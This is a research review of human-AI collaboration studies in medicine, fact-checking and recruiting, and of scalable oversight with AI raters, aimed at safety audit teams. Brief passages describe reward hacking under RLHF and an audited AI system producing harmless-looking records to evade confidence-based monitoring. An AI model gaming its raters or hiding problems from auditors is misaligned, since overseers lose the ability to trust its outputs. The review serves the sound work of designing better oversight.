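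The doctors' answers also seem to have influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed that its supposedly independent analysis tended to follow the answers the doctor had pasted in, despite instructions to analyse the case first. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that either is right, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation is making an error called correlation neglect. An auditor who wants a second opinion from an AI on a transcript should leave their own verdict out of the prompt.

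### When the model's advice is wrong

Wrong advice from language models can mislead doctors, much as planted suggestions misled mammogram readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without it to 82.6% with it. The model cited sources for its answers, and the physicians rated whether each source supported the answer.

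| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians showed less under-reliance on the model, and much more over-reliance, when sources seemed to support it. If the sources caused both changes, they would raise accuracy only where chances to gain from correct advice outnumber chances to lose from wrong advice by more than about four to three. A good model easily meets that condition, so average accuracy can rise while each of the model's errors becomes more dangerous. But the sources may not be the whole cause, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to say that a source supported it.

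An auditor could face the same problem with an AI that quotes lines from a transcript to justify an all-clear. The quotations may be accurate but leave out the line that matters.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap between the model alone and doctors using it has narrowed. The change came from how doctors consulted the model, and perhaps from who took part, rather than from newer models, since both diagnostic trials used versions of GPT-4. Even so, *AI Consilium* reports that in the 2026 version of Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

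Newer models could move the gap in either direction, because they give better advice but also raise the score that an assisted doctor has to match. Small trials won't settle this, because they can reliably detect only large differences. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial that enrolled doctors in January 2026 and was calculated to need 35 per group to detect a difference of 16 percentage points. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 360 per group.

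### AI Consult in Kenya

In early 2024, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a button to request feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

The next version, AI Consult, checked the record automatically whenever a clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis or the medications (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared on screen, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but the clinician still made every decision.

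From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without the tool, the model ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts without showing them, so the researchers could compare what clinicians did after seeing an alert with what they would have done without it.

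To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
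| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

This is augmentation, though many errors remained. The study didn't test the model alone, so it can't show complementarity.

The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to have produced these results. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, and those without it wrote about 490. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would look worse than one whom the AI had reminded to record it. That could explain part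 of the large improvement in history-taking. It is less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, because the records showed which drugs the clinician had prescribed.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians' ratings showed 12.7%. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that score well with a language model. Audit teams could overestimate the benefit of AI help in the same way if they used one model to help auditors and a similar one to grade them.

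### Alerts that clinicians ignored

The alerts had little effect at first. In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Diagnostic errors fell by only 6% and treatment errors by only 4%, and both reductions could be due to chance. Some alerts arrived too late because the system was slow. Others required more history than clinicians normally record, or tests that Penda didn't offer. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, until the developers fixed the problem.

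Penda adjusted the prompts and made the system faster. Managers and experienced colleagues coached clinicians, and each clinician learned how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. That share fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at 40% in the other group. The improvement came from both the tool and the management campaign, so a clinic that only installed the software shouldn't expect the same results. Some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue after these changes.

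Ignoring an alert was sometimes reasonable. Physician raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The colour of alerts about tests did not predict errors, with error rates of about 30% for every colour.

The tool also lengthened the median visit by 26%, from 13.0 minutes without it to 16.4 with it. An audit team that adopted a similar system would have to decide whether its auditors should spend that extra time resolving alerts or reading more transcripts.

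### What happened to the patients

Fewer errors did not detectably improve patients' health. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

Patients' later behaviour is also a poor measure of care. Those given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

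Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. In both cases, the model had produced red alerts that might have helped. The clinician in the group without AI couldn't see them, and the patient in the AI group came during the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on screen. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. This is only moderately reassuring, because the review depended on staff noticing and reporting problems.

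OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and helped analyse and report the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the tool ran on one of its models. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group each visit came from limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the main comparison, but it is still a good reason to want a replication by researchers without a stake in the product.

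### Finding growths after AI is switched off

Clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits with a red alert at the first check of at least one section fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. But the red alerts were based on the model's own judgement. The study also had no later period without the tool, so we don't know whether the clinicians would have kept the improvement.

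*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what doctors do without AI once they are used to it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an Olympus AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

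| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, randomised trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it may already have lost some skill.

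Something other than the introduction of AI may have lowered detection in the second period, with AI making up part of the loss. The last row of the table also fits this explanation, since even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction, although that fall could be due to chance.

One obvious possible explanation is that Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. This change probably affected which patients doctors saw. It didn't necessarily make doctors busier, because the additional examinations partly replaced screening ones that the study didn't count. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but this can't account for every difference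 between patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were rushing.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped by 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be due to chance. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which might partly be regression to the mean. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change, though they were too rare for a precise comparison.

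The study prompted several letters. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov pointed to eye-tracking research suggesting that doctors using AI search less of the image. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argued that doctors may put their effort into other parts of the examination when AI takes over the searching. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

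### A Norwegian test, and what doctors keep practising

A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI called GI Genius. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.

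| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian result makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI fell by 31% after adjustment. In Norway, the confidence interval for the change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a smaller loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

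The two studies may not contradict each other, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary effect would be a problem for a hospital whose AI is switched off on some days or breaks down occasionally.

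Other evidence suggests that doctors can learn from using AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection of growths without AI did not decline after they started using it, and those who were already good at finding growths continued to improve. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, conclude that trainees who learned with AI later performed better independently, but they studied only six doctors.

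Different ways of using AI leave people different things to practise, though none of this research shows which way best preserves skill. AI Consult let clinicians reach their own decision before it commented. The colonoscopy AI marked growths while doctors were still searching, so on days with AI they had fewer chances to find one by themselves. Similarly, an auditor who reads an AI's summary before opening a transcript could get little practice at finding problems unaided.

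Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly practise with the AI off, and that separate records be kept of how well they perform with and without it. An audit team could apply this advice by having auditors review some transcripts without AI every month. Some of these transcripts would need to contain known problems, because problems are so rare in ordinary transcripts.

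## Automating only the confident cases in fact-checking

A person still judged every case in the Swedish and German screening programmes and the Kenyan clinics. The plan for dividing chest X-rays would have let the AI decide some cases alone (selective automation), but it was only a calculation. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which shares two authors with that plan, later tested the idea with people who checked factual claims. The most accurate policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain claims. Showing people the AI's predictions for those claims added almost nothing. The August 2026 version also estimates that people would add very little to a newer model.

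### The claims, the AI and the participants

The claims came from FEVEROUS, a database of about 80,000 statements that annotators wrote from Wikipedia text and tables. Other annotators labelled them true or false. Agarwal and colleagues removed claims that were badly written, impossible to settle or likely to go out of date. Of the 41,969 left, 65.4% were true.

The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each claim was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers sorted the claims into 200 bins by probability and replaced each claim's probability with the share of claims in its bin that were true. The AI alone was right on 73.3% of claims.

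The participants were American adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. For each claim, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. Unlike the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, they learned the right answer after every claim.

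*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with two rounds. In July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 claims each and always saw the AI's probability. That September, 2,000 other participants judged 40 claims each, eight under each of five policies. Agarwal and colleagues registered the five policies and their cut-offs in an amendment dated August 20, so they couldn't adjust them after seeing the second round's results.

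### Deciding which claims to automate

Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a claim is true. An AI that decides alone calls the claim true if *x* is above 50% and false if it is below, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). For example, it is right 80% of the time when *x* is either 80% or 20%.

*V*(*x*) is the accuracy of people who see *x*. The method has four steps:

1. Calibrate the AI's scores on cases with known answers.
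2. Show people the AI's probability on many such cases, and measure how often they are right at each value of *x*. This gives *V*(*x*).
3. Automate the cases where max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is higher than *V*(*x*).
4. Use the shape of *V*(*x*) to decide how much of the AI's prediction to show people on the remaining cases.

Suppose a team has 100 claims in three groups. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Claims | *x* | AI alone | People who see *x* | Who should decide |
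|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |
| B | 30 | 50% | 50% | 65% | People |
| C | 30 | 15% | 85% | 78% | AI |

The AI alone would get 78.5 claims right on average, and people who saw its predictions would get 78.1. Giving group B to people and the rest to the AI would raise the total to 83.

*V*(*x*) reflects everything that affects people's accuracy, including mistrust of the AI and lack of effort, so a designer can choose a policy without knowing why people respond as they do. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic. *V*(*x*) can also be used to detect misuse of the AI. People who used the probability correctly would be at least as accurate as the AI, since they could always copy its answer. In groups A and C, people would have done better by copying it.

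### When hiding a prediction could help

People who see a confident prediction may stop looking for evidence themselves. If so, hiding the prediction or making it vaguer could improve their answers.

Suppose a calibrated AI gives half of a set of claims a 30% probability of being true and the other half 70%. A designer could show "50%" for all of them, which would still be calibrated because half the claims are true. If people are right 70% of the time when they see 30% or 70%, but only 62% of the time when they see 50%, showing 50% lowers accuracy by 8 points. But if seeing 50% makes people search so thoroughly that they are right 76% of the time, it raises accuracy by 6 points.

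On a graph of *V*(*x*), a straight line between two points gives people's average accuracy when they see each case's exact prediction. The curve between those points gives their accuracy when they see only the average prediction. If the curve is convex, meaning it never rises above such a line, exact predictions are always at least as good as vaguer ones. If it rises above the line somewhere, vaguer predictions could help there.

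This reasoning assumes that people who see "50%" do equally well whether the AI actually predicted 50% or the designer merged two different predictions. The assumption fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, the designer merges claims that the AI correctly rates as 100% likely to be true with claims it correctly rates as 0% likely. People with the same evidence would judge all of these claims correctly, but they could only guess on claims where the AI actually predicted 50%.

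In the experiment, the correlation between people's unaided answers and the AI's was only 0.13 for true claims and 0.20 for false ones, probably partly because people could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Automating only the confident cases is riskier when people and the AI examine the same material, as they did with the chest X-rays.

### Too much confidence in their own evidence

In the first round, participants were right on 73.5% of claims, almost the same as the AI alone. But they did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. At 24%, for example, they were right about 73% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI.

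Participants were also overconfident. Of the claims they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false.

People might fail to follow a good AI because they trust it too little or because they trust their own evidence too much. To separate these causes, Agarwal and colleagues compared second-round answers given with and without the AI's probability. The answers without it show how informative people's own evidence was, and the answers with it show how people combined that evidence with the AI's probability. According to the resulting model, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while giving the AI its proper weight would have raised it by only 0.1.

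In a simpler model like the one for radiologists, where a weight of 1 is correct, participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Suppose the AI gives a claim a 75% chance of being true, and a participant finds independent evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The correct probability that the claim is true is then 60%.

| | Probability that the claim is true | Participant's answer |
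|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 60% | True |
| Participants' weights | 44% | False |
| Only the AI's weight corrected | 49.7% | False |
| Only the weight on own evidence corrected | 55% | True |

The radiologists, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. That is plausible, but the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. The analysis of overconfidence was not preregistered, and it assumes all participants combined evidence in the same way.

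If overconfidence is the main problem, telling people to trust the AI more won't help much. Feedback may not be enough either, since these participants learned the right answer after every claim and remained overconfident.

### What happened under the five policies

The first-round curve was roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96). The method's best policy was therefore to show people the exact probability whenever they made the decision. It predicted the highest accuracy from automating decisions on claims with a probability below 33% or above 69%.

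The second round tested this policy and four others. In one of those four, the probability people saw was always 24%, 57% or 81%, like a red, yellow or green light. The times in the table are averages over all claims, including those nobody had to read.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
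| People with one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Confident claims automated, people without AI on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Confident claims automated, people with AI on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's probability on every claim, and it took less than half as much human time. This is complementarity, although the gain is small. People without AI did only 3.5 points better than someone who called every claim true, so they had limited knowledge to add.

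When the AI decided the claims it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points (p = 0.44, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly −0.3 to 0.7 points). People's accuracy varied little across the uncertain range, so knowing whether the AI's probability was 45% or 60% hardly helped. Hiding the probability also saved time, because the best cut-offs then gave people fewer claims to check, only those between about 40% and 67%. A team that pays for its reviewers' time might reasonably prefer to hide it.

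AI assistance was much more useful when people had to make every decision, raising accuracy by 3.5 points. In that setting, the three simple probabilities worked as well as the exact ones.

More elaborate ways of combining people and AI would probably have gained little. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best statistical rule for combining participants' answers with the AI's predictions would have been right on 75.3% of claims, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy. They also considered exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it, for example by showing 100% whenever its actual confidence was at least 75%. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people believed the exaggerated numbers, but would fall to 73.3% once people learned to discount them, slightly lower than if they were shown the AI's actual confidence.

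The close match between predicted and measured accuracy is weaker evidence for the two automation policies, because part of the match is built in. The AI decided more than half of the claims under these policies, and the researchers used its calibrated probabilities to calculate its accuracy on those claims for both the predicted and the measured figures. The two figures could therefore differ only on the claims that people judged.

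The other policies are a better test, and the method did fairly well on them. It predicted that people would be right 73% of the time when shown 24% and 79% of the time when shown 81%, and the measured figures were 73% and 78%. But it underestimated the accuracy of people without AI by 1.6 points. Claims that were easy for the AI were probably somewhat easier for people too, which violates the method's assumption that only the displayed probability matters.

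### Less effort when the AI is confident

Participants in the first round spent about 40% less time on a claim when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability, but some of the claims rated certain may have been easier. Comparing similar claims with and without the AI's probability gives a better estimate of its effect. Seeing the probability reduced the time per claim by 7.0 seconds when it was above 75% and by 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%. The reduction for probabilities in between was only 1.0 second, which could be due to chance.

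This did little damage. On claims that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, people's own evidence would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. There was no clear loss on other claims. It is also sensible to spend less time on claims where the AI is very confident, provided its confidence is justified.

An earlier experiment, reported in Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, suggested a more serious problem. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

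Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or perfect recommendations. The two imperfect algorithms came from software engineers in a 2020 study. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it. The results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

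| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better algorithm "fell asleep at the wheel", and that a worse AI can therefore produce better decisions, but the evidence is weak. Recruiters' accuracy differed by one point between the 75% and 85% accurate algorithms, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

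Recruiters with the better algorithm spent about as long on each application as recruiters without AI, so the times don't show that it made them lazy, either. Recruiters with the worse algorithm spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they were checking its advice, but they didn't click on significantly more of the candidates' information.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters given an algorithm that was 85% accurate would have done much better by following it every time. They averaged 74%, so they overruled it too often or on the wrong cases. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time followed it in only 85% of cases. This looks more like under-reliance on the AI than inattention.

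Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two algorithms differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected the recruiters' effort, so the experiment can't show that accuracy alone did.

How often recruiters followed the AI is also hard to reconcile with their accuracy. They reportedly followed the 75%-accurate algorithm in 53% of cases and were right in 75.4% of all cases. If both figures are true, they overruled about 95% of its mistakes, which is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time without help. The 53% figure may measure something other than how often they agreed with the algorithm.

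Dell'Acqua's advice to consider a less accurate AI makes sense only where a person must make the decision and a more accurate AI actually makes that person's decisions worse. If the decision can be automated, a firm would do better to let the 85%-accurate algorithm make it than to use a worse algorithm to keep recruiters engaged.

### What a better AI would leave for people

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. They kept the first-round *V*(*x*) and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with the newer model's on a sample of 5,000 claims. No one repeated the experiment with participants.

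| AI | AI alone | People with AI on every claim | Best policy | Claims left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, people would still judge about one claim in seven, but their judgements would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of these claims are close to the cut-offs, where people are only slightly better than the AI. Requiring people to decide every claim would lower accuracy by more than three points.

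The estimate assumes that people would respond to a 60% prediction from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. But claims that a model can't settle by searching the web are probably also hard for people with a Google link, so people might add even less than the table suggests.

The newer model's score may also understate its accuracy. The researchers examined 20 claims on which it disagreed with the label and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. Some of the errors attributed to people or AI in this experiment are therefore errors in the labels.

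### What an audit team would have to change

An audit team can't reuse the 33% and 69% cut-offs from this experiment, because the participants were Prolific workers, not trained auditors. Auditors who knew more than the AI about certain transcripts would have a higher *V*(*x*), and the best policy would give them more cases. The team would have to measure *V*(*x*) with its own auditors, using transcripts with known answers.

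A safety audit would also need a different objective. The experiment counted all errors equally, and about a third of the claims were false. Safety problems are much rarer, and missing one does more harm. In the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 transcripts contained a problem, an AI that gave every transcript a 2% chance of containing a problem would be more accurate than the auditor, so the rule would automate every case and the audit would find no problems.

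Weighting the errors solves this. If a missed problem counts as much as 50 false alarms, passing all 1,000 transcripts unread gives a penalty of 20 × 50 = 1,000. The auditor missed two problems and raised 49 false alarms, for a penalty of 2 × 50 + 49 = 149, so the auditor should read the transcripts unless the time needed outweighs the difference. The method allows this weighting because *V*(*x*) can measure penalties instead of accuracy. But as with CoDoC, an ordinary sample would contain too few problems to measure those penalties reliably.

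Most safety audits also need more than a yes-or-no answer. An auditor may have to say what went wrong, how serious it is and whether it is likely to happen again. Agarwal and colleagues show how to extend the method to several categories, but they tested it only on true and false claims.

The Wikipedia claims were politically neutral, and nobody had designed them to fool the AI. But in a safety audit, the system being audited might produce records that look harmless. If these records make the auditing AI confident that nothing is wrong, selective automation will keep them from the people who might have noticed the problem.

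Calibration is the most fragile part of the method. GPT-4o's probabilities were almost guaranteed to be calibrated, because the researchers had adjusted them using the same claims that the participants judged. An audit team would have to calibrate its AI on old transcripts and use it on new ones. Suppose the AI gives each transcript in a new batch a 2% chance of containing a problem, but 20% of them contain a new kind of failure. A policy that automates all cases with such low scores would pass the whole batch. Poor calibration also harms any other form of confidence-based routing.

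Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI as the cases slowly change. But recalibrating requires recent cases with known answers, including ones the AI was confident about. Under selective automation, nobody checks the confident cases unless the team sets aside a random sample for people to judge.

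## People and AI rating the outputs of other AI systems

AI developers need people to judge what their models write, but people often can't tell whether it is right. An AI rater, a model that judges other models' outputs, can help them or take over some of the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI rater on factual statements written by Google's Gemini. The rater was more accurate than people, and accuracy was higher still when people judged the statements it was unsure about and the rater judged the rest. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same split on a much wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. People did better than the AI on the statements it was unsure about in Jain and colleagues' study, but in Xu and colleagues' study they got most of those questions wrong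 too.

### Why developers need raters

Developers train chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same question, and another model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. This works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing a good one. But the chatbot learns to write whatever raters prefer, so if they keep missing subtle bugs in tidy code, training rewards that code despite the bugs.

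Rating AI outputs gets harder for people as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to find. Replacing people with an AI rater solves this only partly, because the rater may share blind spots with the model it rates, and developers still need human judgements to check how good the rater is. Research on combining human and AI raters is called "scalable oversight" or "amplified oversight".

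### CriticGPT and computer code

In an early attempt, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out bugs in ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into the code, so that it knew which bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught many more of these than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT reported but more than people working alone did. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the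 time. The code samples were short, and most of the bugs were each confined to one place. AI agents now change many files at once, so these results may not apply to reviewing their work.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who checked the answer with its comments found a serious fault 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a second person checked "flawless" answers without comments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and its comments may have persuaded some people of faults that weren't there. Even so, an audit team could use AI in this way to choose which approved transcripts to read again.

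### Checking sentences from Gemini

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave its users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict, and this measure was fairly well calibrated.

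The human raters were 475 Prolific workers, who could also search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

For confidence-based routing, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote otherwise. People decided 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On these, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain is the share of sentences people decide multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

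*14.6% × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points*

This brought the accuracy of the combination to 89.3%, so it achieved complementarity. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably overstates the gain somewhat. But the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs below 74%, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### What to show the raters

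Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The AI was less accurate than those people on these sentences, but its searches might still be useful even when its verdict was wrong.

They divided another group of Prolific workers into ten conditions of about 72 people each. Raters in one condition had no AI help, and those in the others saw different parts of the AI's output. In the "debate" condition, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The table shows how eight forms of help changed accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with no help. "Yes" means the change was statistically significant.

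| What raters saw | Better when the AI was right? | Worse when the AI was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No | No |
| Search results and selected quotations | Yes | No |
| Quotations and reasoning | Yes | Not clearly |
| Verdict | Yes | Not clearly |
| Verdict and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Yes | Yes |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Yes | Yes |
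| Debate | No | No |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, despite an on-screen warning that the AI could be wrong. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this. Raters who saw only search results or a debate did about as well as raters without help, perhaps because they ignored the material.

Showing raters quotations without a verdict gave the best results. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdicts were more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%. But judging by the paper's other figures, their accuracy was only about 45% when the AI was wrong.

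Overall accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% without help and 73.3% with quotations. No other form of help produced a significant improvement. The evidence for quotations is fairly weak, because a p-value of 0.023 would not survive a strict correction for nine comparisons. The pattern does make sense, since raters can copy a verdict but have to decide for themselves what a quotation implies. An AI could similarly help an auditor by listing relevant passages of a transcript without saying whether they show a problem, though the auditor would still depend on the AI to choose the right passages.

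### Why assistance paid only after routing

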